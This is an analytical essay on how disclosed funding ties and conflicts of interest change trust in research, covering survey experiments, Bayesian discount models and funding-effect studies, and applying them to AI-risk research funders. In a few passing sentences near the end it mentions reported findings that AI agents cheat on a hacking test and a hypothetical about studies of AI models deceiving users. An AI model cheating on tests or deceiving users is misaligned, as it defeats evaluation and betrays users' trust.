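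This is the best evidence that disclosure can have no effect on experts, but it applies more narrowly than it seems to, because the journal's form covers all sorts of support, including government grants. Of the 525 papers in the trial that reported a conflict, only 115 reported money from a company. When a paper reported a conflict, reviewers on average disagreed that its authors had "significant conflicts of interest". For the papers with company funding, the scores were again almost the same (2.88 with the forms and 2.85 without), but with so few papers the true effect could be a fall of up to 0.24 points, or about 8 per cent.

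The reviewers were also judging whether a paper deserved publication, which is not quite the same as judging whether its conclusion is true. A reviewer may think the work was done well and still want to see it replicated. Reviewers also study the full paper, which most readers never do, so they have less need to use the funding disclosure as a shortcut for judging it.

### Why invented studies may overstate the effect

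John and colleagues give several reasons to expect larger effects in experiments that use vignettes, the short invented descriptions found in most of this research. A vignette contains only a few facts, so the funder stands out more than it would in a full paper. Participants often read several vignettes with different funders, which encourages them to compare the funders. Doctors also know that they are supposed to distrust industry and may answer accordingly.

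All of these problems affect Kesselheim's experiment. Each doctor saw every type of funding statement and knew that the study was about funding, so the odds ratio of 0.52 probably overstates how negatively doctors react to a funding statement in an ordinary journal article.

Comparison between vignettes cannot explain the other large effects, because Besley's participants each read about only one partnership and Lacasse and Leo's each read only one vignette. John and colleagues mention a study that disguised its purpose by showing each doctor only one summary, and it found no effect. But Lacasse and Leo describe an earlier trial in which readers of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, received one of two versions of an article on shingles. Readers found the article less believable when its authors declared that they worked for a drug company.

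The Pew survey provides some support for the idea of an approved answer. Among Americans who knew a lot about science, 80 per cent said industry funding lowers their trust, compared with 30 per cent of those who knew little. Educated people may have learned what they are expected to say, or they may just as well have learned how tobacco companies used research and be answering sincerely. The Dutch psychiatrists knew the approved answer, since they gave it when asked, yet their ratings of the trial hardly changed. Apparently, knowing the answer affects a rating only if something also draws the reader's attention to the funder.

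Differences in how prominent the tie was may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The table compares the studies that published average ratings and shows each change as a percentage of the rating readers gave without the tie.

| Study | Readers | Where they learned of the tie | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacasse and Leo | Hospital staff | Before the findings, together with ghostwriting | Down 39% |
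| Besley and colleagues | US public | In a short text about who the partners were | Down 18% and 15% |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | French GPs | Below the conclusions | Down 11%, not significant |
| Tijdink and colleagues | Dutch psychiatrists | In the author details and a line at the bottom | Down 3%, not significant |
| John and colleagues | Peer reviewers | In a separate email | Up 4%, not significant |

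Trust fell most where the financial tie was hard to miss, but the studies differ in other ways too. Lacasse and Leo described a professor who took $100,000 a year and signed someone else's work, while many of the peer reviewers learned of nothing more serious than a government grant. The reviewers also had a whole manuscript to examine, while the members of the public had no results. Five studies are too few to separate the effects of a tie's prominence, its seriousness and the reader's expertise.

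A funding statement at the end of a paper probably does little to lower expert readers' trust, and the best estimates of the effect are close to zero. For members of the public who have just read that a company is involved, a 15 to 20 per cent drop in trust is a reasonable guess, though it is based on hypothetical research involving a single food company.

The criticism of vignettes therefore matters less when the question is how people react to an accusation. John and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a journal forwards a routine disclosure form, which a vignette imitates poorly. But a newspaper reader who saw Redwood's $36 million grant in a headline learned about the funder before the finding, much as Lacasse and Leo's participants did, and had no manuscript to study afterwards.

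## Which ties cost most trust, and with which readers

Most experiments on disclosed funding have tested only one kind of tie, a company's payment for research or to its author. AI researchers can have many others, such as owning shares in a lab, using its models for free, hoping to work there, or having written a book that commits them to one side. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) tested a range of ties on the same readers, so the ties can be compared. None of their examples was about AI.

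### Nine vignettes and three groups of readers

The survey ran in September and October 2023, and each respondent read nine short vignettes in random order. Two were about science. In one, a testing company hired by the firm that caused an industrial accident says the respondent's house is free of toxic substances. In the other, a study finds that a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, and the study's author has taken consulting fees or research money from the manufacturer.

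Five vignettes were about economic research with a financial or professional tie. One researcher, who studied a profitable trading strategy, had received money from a company that used such strategies. Another, who studied supermarket mergers, had been an expert witness in a similar case. A third, who found that chief executives were underpaid, wanted a seat on a company's board or later got one. The other two of the five, on ride-sharing and credit cards, were about who supplied the data. The remaining vignettes were about researchers' opinions. A study of income tax was by someone who had written a book in favour of higher taxes, and a study of abortion access and women's earnings was by a large donor to the Democrats or the Republicans.

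In each vignette, respondents first read the finding and rated how much they believed it on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They then learned about the tie and rated how it changed their trust on a seven-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust. Details such as the amount of money varied at random. Barrios and colleagues told all respondents that the articles came from highly reputable peer-reviewed journals. In nearly every vignette, they also said that the author had disclosed the tie, so that nobody would lose trust because of a cover-up.

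The "selected" economists belonged to two prestigious research networks or to an expert panel at the University of Chicago. Of those the researchers reached, 18 per cent replied and 469 gave usable answers. Another 777 came from a much larger list of economists, of whom 8 per cent replied. The polling company YouGov supplied 1,500 members of the American public, 1,280 of whom passed an attention check. Economists therefore make up almost half of the respondents in the survey's overall averages, so the figures for the public alone are a better guide to how newspaper readers might react.

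Barrios and colleagues converted the answers into percentages by counting a tie that "somewhat" undermined trust as a 20 per cent loss, one that "seriously" undermined it as a 50 per cent loss, and complete distrust as a 100 per cent loss. They treated gains in the same way. The two middle values are guesses. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to translate the same phrases, it gave 50 per cent for "somewhat" and 75 per cent for "seriously". If half of a group chose each of those answers, the average loss would be 35 per cent with the researchers' values and 62.5 per cent with the model's. The survey therefore ranks the ties by lost trust much more reliably than it measures the size of each loss.

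Respondents also had to report how a disclosure had changed their trust. They could tell from the question that the researchers expected disclosures to matter, and the introduction had already said that the survey was about conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues compared reactions to early and late vignettes and found no significant difference, but this comparison could not detect an effect of the introduction, because everybody had read it.

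In January 2026 the team added an experiment without this weakness to its public registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023). They planned to recruit 20,878 Americans and show each of them only one vignette, giving the finding either alone or with the tie, so nobody would have to report a change of mind. The experiment was due to end in March 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. Much smaller losses of trust in this experiment would suggest that the earlier survey partly recorded what people thought they ought to say.

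### Control over the results

On average, a tie lowered trust by 28 per cent, which corresponds to a 39 per cent fall in a paper's value under the researchers' probability model. The table shows the percentage of trust that readers lost for selected ties, with a plus sign where trust rose.

| What readers learned | All | Public | Other economists | Selected economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that supplied the data kept a right of review | 52 | 46 | 58 | 55 |
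| Firm that caused an accident hired the safety testers | 51 | 52 | 51 | 49 |
| Author was seeking a seat on a company's board | 42 | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| Author had consulting fees from a trading company | 40 | 45 | 39 | 29 |
| Author had a research grant from a trading company | 34 | 38 | 33 | 28 |
| Author was a consultant to the drug's maker | 36 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Company supplied the data, and the result suited it | 27 | 32 | 23 | 20 |
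| Author had written a book with the same conclusion | 12 | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| Company that supplied the data waived its right of review | +12 | +3 | +23 | +19 |

Readers lost most trust when the credit card company had kept the right to review the paper before publication. In this vignette the company could also control which findings became public, so it might have withheld a different result, and readers could not tell from the published paper whether it had. When the company gave up these rights, trust rose by 12 per cent on average, but economists accounted for nearly all of the gain. The public's trust rose by only 3 per cent, which could easily be chance. Economists who had used private data or worked as consultants valued the waiver most, probably because they knew what such agreements can contain.

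The accident vignette reduced trust almost as much, and all three groups reacted alike. Of the nine vignettes, it most closely resembles a company paying for a safety assessment of its own product. However, respondents had to imagine poison in their own homes, which may have made them unusually wary.

Trust fell less when a company supplied data but did not control the results. In the ride-sharing study, it fell by 27 per cent when the company's data led to a finding that suited the company, and by 13 per cent when the finding did not. In the second case, economists' trust fell by only about 5 per cent but the public's fell by 21 per cent, so many people seem to have treated the company's involvement as a bad sign whatever the study found. When the data came from the city government and anyone could use them, trust rose by about 4 per cent.

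Hopes of a future reward can also reduce trust. Readers lost 42 per cent of their trust in the study of executive pay if its author was seeking a board seat at the time, and 30 per cent if a company nominated the author two years after publication. The nomination would not appear in any disclosure, because it had not happened when the paper came out.

*Awareness and Perceptions among Members of a Japanese Cancer Patient Advocacy Group* found that 81 per cent of respondents said they would trust doctors less for owning shares in the drug industry, compared with 62 per cent for lecture fees and 38 per cent for free drug samples. Share ownership is the tie at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic and its donors, and the Pew survey did not test it. Neither survey measured how much trust respondents would lose.

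Readers were more forgiving of an author's earlier opinions. Trust in the study that favoured higher taxes fell by 12 per cent when readers learned that its author had already written a book supporting them. Economists' trust rose slightly when the study contradicted the book, as one would expect if they regarded the finding as a claim against interest. The public's trust fell by 19 per cent whether the study agreed with the book or contradicted it.

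Barrios and colleagues have a tie of this kind themselves, because one of them, Luigi Zingales, wrote an essay in 2013 about the capture of economists by business. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they list other interests, including Zingales's role as an adviser to a financial start-up, but none of these gives them an obvious reason to exaggerate readers' distrust. The 2013 essay might, though by the survey's measure it deserves only a small reduction in trust.

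### Why the amount matters so little

A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced readers' trust in the trading study's author by 37 per cent, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44 per cent. A payment a hundred times larger added only seven percentage points to the loss. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than companies buying results. If companies bought conclusions, $1 million should worry readers far more than $10,000, since few academics would risk their reputations for the smaller sum.

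Motivated reasoning means judging evidence less strictly when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. A researcher on good terms with a client may accept a convenient result at once but check an inconvenient one three times, without noticing the difference. A small fee could create that sympathy for the client, and a much larger one might not add much to it.

This explanation is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it, because it only records what readers believe about researchers. The small effect may also have come from the survey's design. Each respondent saw only one sum, and it is hard to judge whether $10,000 is a lot without another fee to compare it with. The scale also had only three grades of lost trust, so anyone who thought that $10,000 "seriously" undermined the study would have had to choose complete distrust to rate a larger sum as worse. The selected economists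 did respond to the size of a grant: their trust fell by 21 per cent at $10,000 and by 32 per cent at $1 million.

Mentioning money affected trust more than increasing the amount did. Readers who learned that the merger study's author had been an expert witness for a supermarket chain lost 20 per cent of their trust. Those who also learned that the chain had paid $400,000 lost 36 per cent. Most people could have guessed that expert witnesses are paid, so disclosing the payment probably reduced trust further by drawing attention to it.

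The survey also provides only limited evidence that grants reduce trust less than fees do. In the trading vignette, grants reduced trust by 34 per cent and fees by 40 per cent. In the Alzheimer's vignette the reductions were almost the same (35 and 36 per cent), and the selected economists hardly distinguished between grants and fees in either vignette.

An experiment on researchers more directly supports the idea that research can be biased even when nobody has paid for a particular result. Breznau and Borjas, in *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*, describe how 73 research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. More than half of the roughly 1,200 statistical models showed no clear effect, a quarter showed a reduction, and 17 per cent showed an increase. The original analysis found that teams using similar methods reached similar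 results, whatever they thought about immigration. Breznau and Borjas then found that teams tended to choose methods that favoured their own views. The average effect was small, but only teams with strong views used the methods that produced the most extreme results.

In *The Effects of Public Disclosure of Industry Payments to Physicians on Patient Trust*, Hwong, Sah and Lehmann (2017) had participants look up doctors in an online database of payments from drug and device companies. Participants rated doctors who had received more than $13,000 as less honest than doctors who had received nothing. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of taking any money from the effect of taking a lot. Seeing the payments did not change participants' trust in the medical profession as a whole.

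*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, a survey that followed 1,388 American adults, found that trust in both the profession and respondents' own doctors fell after the government began publishing industry payments to doctors. Trust in their own doctors fell whether or not respondents knew that those doctors had received payments. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but it raises the possibility that news of one doctor's payments makes people suspicious of others who took none.

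### Experts judging their own field

Economists were more forgiving than the public only when the research was in their own discipline. Across the economics vignettes, trust fell by 34 per cent among the public, 25 per cent among the selected economists and 29 per cent among the other economists. In the science vignettes, it fell by 42 to 44 per cent in all three groups.

The same thing happened among economists, who lost less trust in the study closer to their own field. When the merger study's author had earned $400,000 as a private company's witness, industrial-organisation economists, who study competition between companies, lost 23 per cent of their trust in it, and financial economists lost 39 per cent. When the trading study's author had earned $1 million in fees, financial economists lost 15 per cent and industrial-organisation economists 36 per cent.

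Barrios and colleagues concluded, by elimination, that economists underestimate the bias of close colleagues because admitting it would mean admitting their own. The other explanation they considered was that specialists already expect conflicts in their field, so a disclosure surprises them less. In that case specialists should have trusted the findings less to begin with, and they did not.

A third possibility is that financial economists know more than other people about whether a trading strategy is likely to work, and so rely less on who paid the author when they judge the study. That would also explain why specialists tended to trust findings in their own field slightly more at the outset. Barrios and colleagues rule out expertise as the explanation because all the respondents had doctorates in economics, but a doctorate does not make someone an expert in every branch of the subject.

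The samples are also very small. The survey had about 70 industrial-organisation economists and 130 financial economists, randomly split among several versions of each vignette, so only about a dozen industrial-organisation economists would have read about the $1 million consulting fee.

A right of review reduced economists' trust more than the public's, and professional loyalty does not explain this difference either. About 40 per cent of the selected economists had used private data that outsiders could not get, compared with 7 per cent of the public, so they had more reason to excuse such arrangements. Leniency is clearer in medicine. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a 1998 study in which doctors considered gifts from drug companies less influential and more acceptable than patients did.

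### Political sympathies

Political ties reduced readers' trust by 17 per cent on average, but that average includes authors whose findings went against their own party. When the finding suited the party, trust fell by about a quarter. A Republican donor who found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings lost 32 per cent of readers' trust, and a Democratic donor who found a benefit lost 19 per cent. When the finding went against the donor's party, the Republican lost 3 per cent and the Democrat lost 13 per cent.

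Most of the difference between the two parties came from economists. The public marked down the Republican by 33 per cent and the Democrat by 27 per cent for findings that suited their parties, while selected economists marked them down by 33 and 9 per cent. Very few of those economists were Trump voters, so they may have been excusing an author whose politics they shared. Respondents had also found "no effect" harder to believe before they knew anything about the author, which may have made them readier to blame the Republican's politics.

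Barrios and colleagues conclude that Republicans worry more about ideological conflicts than economic ones, and that Democrats do the opposite. Their paper shows the political breakdown only for the selected economists, sorted by their views on social and economic questions. Only about nine of these economists had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and more than 40 per cent were not American citizens. The conclusion may be right, but the public sample, in which 35 per cent had voted for Trump, would test it much better.

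There is better evidence from Britain that politics affects how people react to industry money. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* surveyed a representative sample of adults in October 2020 and analysed 1,337 responses. Each person read about one organisation's scientific work and rated how much they trusted it. People with more conservative views tended to put more trust in science from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The correlation was 0.33, a moderate relationship that accounts for about a ninth of the variation in trust.

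Conservatism had almost no connection with trust in Cancer Research UK, a charity, so conservatives were not simply more trusting of science in general. They also lost less trust in a scientific foundation when they learned that tobacco money funded it. The measure of conservatism was imperfect, because answers to its five questions did not fit together well until the researchers adjusted their statistical model.

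Political ties can also reduce trust in scientific institutions. Petrova (2026), in *Political endorsements by scientific journals reduce public trust in research*, reports on a study in which journals that endorsed political candidates lost the trust of moderate and conservative Americans.

### Readers who have taken a side on AI

None of these studies covered AI, so applying their results to readers of AI research is inference. The most useful clue is that, in all nine vignettes, people who believed a finding less before they learned about the tie then lost a larger share of their trust. Among the public, each step down the five-point scale of initial belief went with an extra loss of 9 to 20 percentage points. The pattern also held when Barrios and colleagues compared the same person's answers to different vignettes, so it cannot be only a difference between suspicious and trusting people.

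Part of this pattern may come from how the survey counted answers. Someone who already thought a finding was absurd could say that the tie made her completely distrust it, and the conversion would record a 100 per cent loss of trust even though she had never trusted the finding.

If readers of AI research behave the same way, someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy will lose more trust in the Hugging Face report after learning about Redwood's grant than someone who was already worried. The worried reader will lose more trust than the skeptic in the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy after learning that Joelle Pineau worked for Meta. Both may sincerely believe they are judging the two papers by the same standard.

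Party loyalty is a less certain guide to which readers will distrust industry ties. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering while he was the White House's AI adviser, although the tobacco survey might suggest that conservatives would be relaxed about industry money in AI research. One explanation is that conservatives object more to regulation than to companies. The tobacco researchers cite earlier work in which conservatives, especially economic libertarians, tended to reject evidence that could lead to more regulation of industry. Such readers might give a company the benefit of the doubt when it plays down a danger, but not when it asks for new laws.

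The differences between ties also suggest which accusations would do the most damage. Saying that Coefficient shares Redwood's fears will probably reduce trust in Redwood less than saying that Coefficient pays Redwood's salaries, even if the shared fears are more likely to cause bias. Claiming that Coefficient could block unwelcome findings would do more harm still. Once readers know about the grant, learning that it was worth $36 million might make little difference, although the survey tested no payment above $1 million.

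AI researchers may tolerate ties that are common in their field, such as free access to models, more than outsiders do. But if they resemble the economists, they will object more strongly than the public to a laboratory that can block a paper's publication, and will give more credit to one that has signed away that power.

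## How large a discount is justified

Experiments on trust measure how much people discount a conflicted finding, which may be more or less than is justified. The justified discount depends on how often such conflicts lead researchers to report false findings. Barrios and colleagues estimate this with a model adapted from one that the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used in 2005 to argue that many published research findings are probably wrong.

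### The chance that a reported finding is true

The model is for studies that test a yes-or-no claim, such as whether a drug works, and report that the answer is yes. It uses four quantities:

- π is the prior, the probability that a reader gives the claim before seeing the study.
- 1 − β is the study's power, the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. β is therefore the chance that it misses one.
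- α is the error rate, the chance that an unbiased study reports an effect that does not exist.
- u is the bias, the share of results that should have been negative but that conflicted researchers report as positive.

If the researchers have no conflict, the probability that their finding is true is

P = (1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

If they have one, the probability is

Q = [(1 − β)π + uβπ] / [(1 − β)π + uβπ + (α + u(1 − α))(1 − π)]

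Both formulas divide the share of tests that correctly report an effect by the share that report one, correctly or not.

Suppose that researchers test 1,000 claims, half of them true, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Without bias, they detect 400 of the 500 true claims and wrongly report 25 of the 500 false ones, so 94 per cent of their 425 reported findings are true. Now suppose that bias leads them to report as positive 30 per cent of the results that would otherwise have been negative (u = 0.3). That adds 30 true claims that the tests had missed and about 143 false ones, and the share of findings that are true falls to 72 per cent. Barrios and colleagues define the conflict-of-interest discount as 1 − Q/P. Here P is the share of findings that are true without bias and Q is the share with it, which gives a discount of about 24 per cent.

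The same bias does much more damage when the claims are less likely to be true. If only 100 of the 1,000 are true, unbiased researchers report 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of their findings are true. Bias adds 6 true claims and about 257 false ones, which lowers the share to 22 per cent. The discount is now about 65 per cent.

### Readers who start from different beliefs

Two people can agree about how much a grant biases researchers and still apply very different discounts. Someone who thinks a particular danger from AI is unlikely should discount a warning from a researcher with a conflict of interest more than someone who thinks the danger is as likely as not.

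For reassuring research, the bias must work in the opposite direction, so 30 per cent of the tests that would have detected the danger are reported as finding nothing. The table uses the same power, error rate and bias as before, and gives the chance that each finding is true, first without a conflict of interest and then with one.

| Reader's prior that the danger is real | Warning is true | Discount | Reassurance is true | Discount |
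|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64%, then 22% | 65% | 98%, then 95% | 3% |
| 50% | 94%, then 72% | 24% | 83%, then 69% | 17% |
| 90% | 99%, then 96% | 3% | 35%, then 20% | 43% |

A sceptic may therefore be consistent in objecting strongly to donor funding behind a warning about AI risk while hardly minding company funding behind a reassurance, and a worried reader may be consistent in doing the opposite.

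They disagree less than these percentages suggest. Goldman measured testimony by how much it multiplies the odds that a claim is true. By that measure, an unconflicted warning should multiply the odds by 16 and a conflicted one by about 2.6 for everyone in the table, whatever they believed beforehand. A reader's prior also doesn't justify assuming a larger u for funders she dislikes. She would need evidence that their money distorts research more than other people's does.

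The prior should also be about the specific claim. A person who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand might still think it quite likely that AI agents would cheat on a hacking test, which is what Redwood reported. Even a sceptic should apply only a fairly small discount to that finding. The model fits forecasts of extinction badly because a forecast has no statistical power or error rate to put into the formula.

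### From lost trust to lost value

Readers in the survey lost 28 per cent of their trust on average when they learned of a conflict of interest, but Barrios and colleagues estimate the average discount at 39 per cent. The discount is larger because readers who know nothing about a paper's funding already allow for a possible conflict.

Suppose that an unconflicted paper deserves 100 points of trust and a conflicted one deserves 61, and that readers expect 39 per cent of papers to have a conflict. Before they see any disclosure, they will give a paper about 85 points, the weighted average. When they learn that it has a conflict, they drop to 61, which is 28 per cent below where they started but 39 per cent below the unconflicted paper. If r is the trust reduction and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, then

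discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r)) = 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) = 0.39

The assumed share of articles with a potential conflict and the resulting discount are both 39 per cent by coincidence. The assumption comes from Barrios and colleagues, who checked by hand 551 articles published in the *American Economic Review* between 2019 and 2023 and found a potential conflict in 38.8 per cent. Usually the authors had relied on data that other people could not freely obtain, or had worked for an organisation with a stake in the results. In the *RAND Journal of Economics*, the share was 28.7 per cent, which would make the discount 35 per cent.

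Members of the public are very unlikely to have known how common conflicts are in one economics journal, so the 39 per cent figure is less reliable than the 28 per cent. The result also depends on which conflicts readers had in mind. Only about 4 per cent of the journal's articles had a research grant from an interested party. The 34 per cent loss of trust for a grant in the trading study becomes a discount of 35 per cent if readers expected grants to be that common, or 46 per cent if they were thinking of conflicts of every kind.

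This matters for AI because many readers may assume that almost every researcher has a funder with a stake in the results. If they expected 80 per cent of papers to be conflicted, the same 28 per cent loss of trust would imply a discount of about 66 per cent. A mild reaction to a disclosure might mean either that readers do not care about funding or that they already distrusted most of the field.

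Professional selectors of research seem to apply a smaller penalty. Barrios and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Leuz and colleagues examined a University of Chicago programme that recommends important new research to family doctors. Disclosed industry ties made an article 7 to 16.5 per cent less likely to be recommended. Barrios's team suspect that the selectors were afraid of offending powerful authors. Alternatively, the selectors may have read the articles closely and had less need to rely on the disclosure.

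### Whether sponsored studies favour the sponsor

All these figures describe what readers believe about conflicts of interest. Researchers test whether readers are right by comparing the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored studies. The tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor is called the funding effect.

Medicine has by far the most data. Barrios and colleagues pooled the results of 53 articles and found an odds ratio of 1.39 for sponsored studies reporting findings that benefit the sponsor, which they described as being 1.4 times more likely. With that odds ratio, if half of all unsponsored studies favoured a product, about 58 per cent of sponsored studies would.

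The pooled figure is probably too low. The team followed the usual practice of giving more weight to articles with more precise results, but one review of 26 antidepressant trials has such a narrow margin of error that it carries more than half the total weight. Their table gives it an odds ratio of only 1.07, even though 13 of its 20 industry-funded trials favoured the drug and none of its six other trials did. Without that review, the pooled odds ratio is about 1.9, according to a rough recalculation from the published table.

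The funding effect also varies greatly between kinds of research. For randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, Barrios and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.26. The antidepressant review also lowers this figure, which is about 3.2 without it. For observational studies, in which researchers do not control who gets what, the odds ratio is 22.4. The team suggest that trials leave less room for judgment because researchers have to register their plans in advance.

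The observational group is small, and its most extreme results come from indoor tanning and tobacco. It also includes work that is not observational in the ordinary sense, such as a 1998 comparison of review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 had conclusions that suited the industry, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews. The reviewers were interpreting much the same published research, so they had a lot of freedom in deciding what it meant.

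A review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also found that industry-sponsored studies favour sponsors more often. The gap appears modest, based on counts that Barrios and colleagues take from a 2018 paper by Lundh's team. Results favoured the product in about 40 per cent of sponsored studies and 33 per cent of the others, while conclusions favoured it in 43 and 39 per cent, respectively.

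Even a thorough reading of a single paper may not reveal bias from its funding. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that, by the standard measures, sponsored studies are at least as well conducted as independent ones. The bias can come from choices that those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of an old one or leaving disappointing results unpublished. This is a serious difficulty for the view that readers should ignore the funder and judge the study.

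Putting the odds ratios into the model gives a rough idea of the discounts they would justify. The table again assumes a power of 0.8 and an error rate of 0.05.

| Evidence on the funding effect | Odds ratio | Discount at a 50% prior | Discount at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 medical articles | 1.39 | 13% | 24% |
| The same without the antidepressant review | 1.9 | 22% | 40% |
| Observational studies only | 22.4 | 45% | 81% |

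By this reckoning, a 39 per cent discount is too harsh for a typical medical finding that had an even chance of being true beforehand, and about right for one that was unlikely to be true. But the calculation counts the whole gap between sponsored and unsponsored studies as bias. Some of the gap may instead arise because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. To the extent that sponsors pick better drugs, the justified discounts are smaller.

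### Central banks and other public bodies

Funders with nothing to sell can have similar effects. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Asatryan and colleagues on the fiscal multiplier, which is how much the economy grows for each unit of government spending. Estimates from government-funded projects were 33 per cent higher than those from unfunded studies.

A 2021 study by Fabo and colleagues examined research on quantitative easing, the policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank employee among its authors found that the policy had a significant effect on output, but only half of the other papers did. The average peak effect was 0.28 on a standardised scale in the central bank papers and 0.11 in the rest.

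Barrios and colleagues used this study to check their survey. They set both the prior and u at 0.5, assumed that readers expect 60 per cent of such papers to be conflicted, and calculated that trust should fall by 16 per cent. They consider this close to the survey result, in which respondents' trust fell by 14.5 per cent when they learned that an economist had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, which is also a public body.

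The match is less impressive than it looks. The team say the vignette behind the 14.5 per cent figure did not mention a payment, but elsewhere they report a loss of only 8 per cent for that version. The 14.5 per cent is exactly halfway between 8 per cent and the 21 per cent loss for a version that did mention a payment.

Their value for u is also too low by their own formula. If half of independent papers find an effect and all central bank papers do, then bias must have turned every negative result into a positive one, so u is 1. Trust should then fall by 26 per cent, and the discount is 47 per cent. A paper that was certain to report an effect is no evidence of one, so a reader who thought an effect was 50 per cent likely before reading the paper should still think so afterwards.

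That discount is right only if bias explains the whole difference. Central bank economists may understand the policy better than outsiders, in which case their higher estimates could be the accurate ones. Central banks may also tend to hire economists who already believe in the policy.

### Honest researchers and selective funders

Industrial selection means hiring or funding people who already agree with the funder. Holman and Bruner (2017) used a computer model in *Experimentation by industrial selection* to argue that it can mislead a whole field without corrupting anybody in it.

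In their simulations, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto describe them, 20 scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments. One works 50 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. Scientists use whichever treatment seems better, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Their methods differ, and some happen to make a treatment look better than it is. The scientists cannot know in advance whose methods do this, but in the model the company that sells the worse treatment knows.

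In the simulation, a company pays the scientists whose methods are most likely to favour its product. The money lets them do more experiments, so their results make up more of what everybody else sees, even though the company does not ask them to change anything. Even modest funding led the simulated scientists away from agreement on the better treatment. This was easier when their methods varied more, because the company had a wider choice of people to support.

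A public funder made matters worse if it rewarded productive scientists, because the scientists the company favoured had done more work and so won the public grants as well. The public funder did better when it ignored industry-funded projects in judging productivity, though in reality it would struggle to identify them all.

Holman and Bruner based the model on a real case. Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, so some researchers believed that suppressing them with drugs would save lives, while others doubted it. Drug companies funded the believers, who had done nothing unethical, and thousands of patients died before the drugs' danger became clear.

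Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that no company could know in advance how often a scientist's methods would favour its product. In their version of the model, the company must learn from experience whom to fund, and it still disrupts agreement among the scientists. Funding scientists at random seemed to counteract the bias. Simulations like these can show that choosing which scientists to fund can mislead a field, but not how often this happens.

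Funding can skew the published evidence even when every researcher is honest. Suppose ten research groups each publish two papers a year on whether AI models deceive their users. Five groups use methods that find deception 70 per cent of the time, and the other five use methods that find it 30 per cent of the time. Of their 20 papers, 10 report deception. A donor then gives the first five groups enough money to publish six papers each a year. Now 24 of the 40 papers report deception, so the proportion has risen from 50 to 60 per cent although nobody has changed a method or altered a result.

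Every researcher in this example is sincere, so evidence of sincerity rebuts a charge of corruption but not one of selection bias.

Selection also calls for a different kind of discount. In the example, each of the funded groups' papers is just as reliable as it would have been without the grant, so a reader who understands the methods has no reason to discount any one paper because of the money. A reader who doesn't understand them can treat the grant as a hint that the group uses methods the donor likes, which justifies some discount. Readers who count papers make the biggest mistake, because the donor has paid for more of them on one side.

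It is often unclear whether financial ties shape researchers' views or result from them. In a 2013 essay cited by Barrios and colleagues, Zingales found that economists who had served on a company's board were four times as likely as others to disagree that chief executives are typically overpaid. Board service may have changed their minds, or companies may have invited economists who already held that view.

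### Concentrated support in social media research

The 2026 audit of social media research by Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggests that the companies' support is selective enough for this to happen. Half of the papers had an industry tie, but only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors did. The team counted the years in which each author had worked with or taken money from each company, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Nearly everyone who had published six or more of the papers had a tie. The audit does not establish whether the companies made these scientists successful or were drawn to scientists who already were.

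Of the 80 academic editors the audit identified, 34 per cent also had ties. In 11 per cent of the cases where an editor with ties handled a paper, the editor had recently written with one of its authors. The audit found no such case among editors without ties.

When reviewers are also counted, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only about one paper in five had no industry ties at any stage. That figure is less certain because they had to assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who had agreed to let journals name them. The estimate also depends on the audit's broad definition of a tie.

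A statement that authors have no conflicts is weak reassurance. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that the journals' rules covered. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes *Science* as reporting that almost a third of all the studies had undisclosed ties. A reader who takes such statements at face value will sometimes apply no discount where one is due.

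The audit recorded the papers' topics but not whether their findings suited the companies, so it does not measure a funding effect. Its authors disclosed their own links to industry. One had an unpaid role in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, and two belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

### Grants for AI research

Holman and Bruner's model requires researchers who use different methods, a field that rewards productivity, and a funder who chooses whom to support. The funder need not be a company or care about profit. Research on AI risk meets all three conditions. Some researchers test models in invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, while others study how models act in ordinary use. A donor who expects AI to be dangerous could easily find the invented scenarios more important, and a company could as easily prefer studies of ordinary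 use. Both could fund excellent work, and the balance of published findings would still partly reflect their budgets.

Coefficient's 2025 call for proposals, with its starred list of favourite topics, is selection of this kind. So is a laboratory's choice of which outside researchers get free access to its models. Coefficient says openly what it is looking for, which makes the selection easier to adjust for but does not remove it. Laboratories can also select by hiring. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that selection may have long-term effects, because funding helps scientists publish and advance in their careers, which gives their views and methods more prestige.

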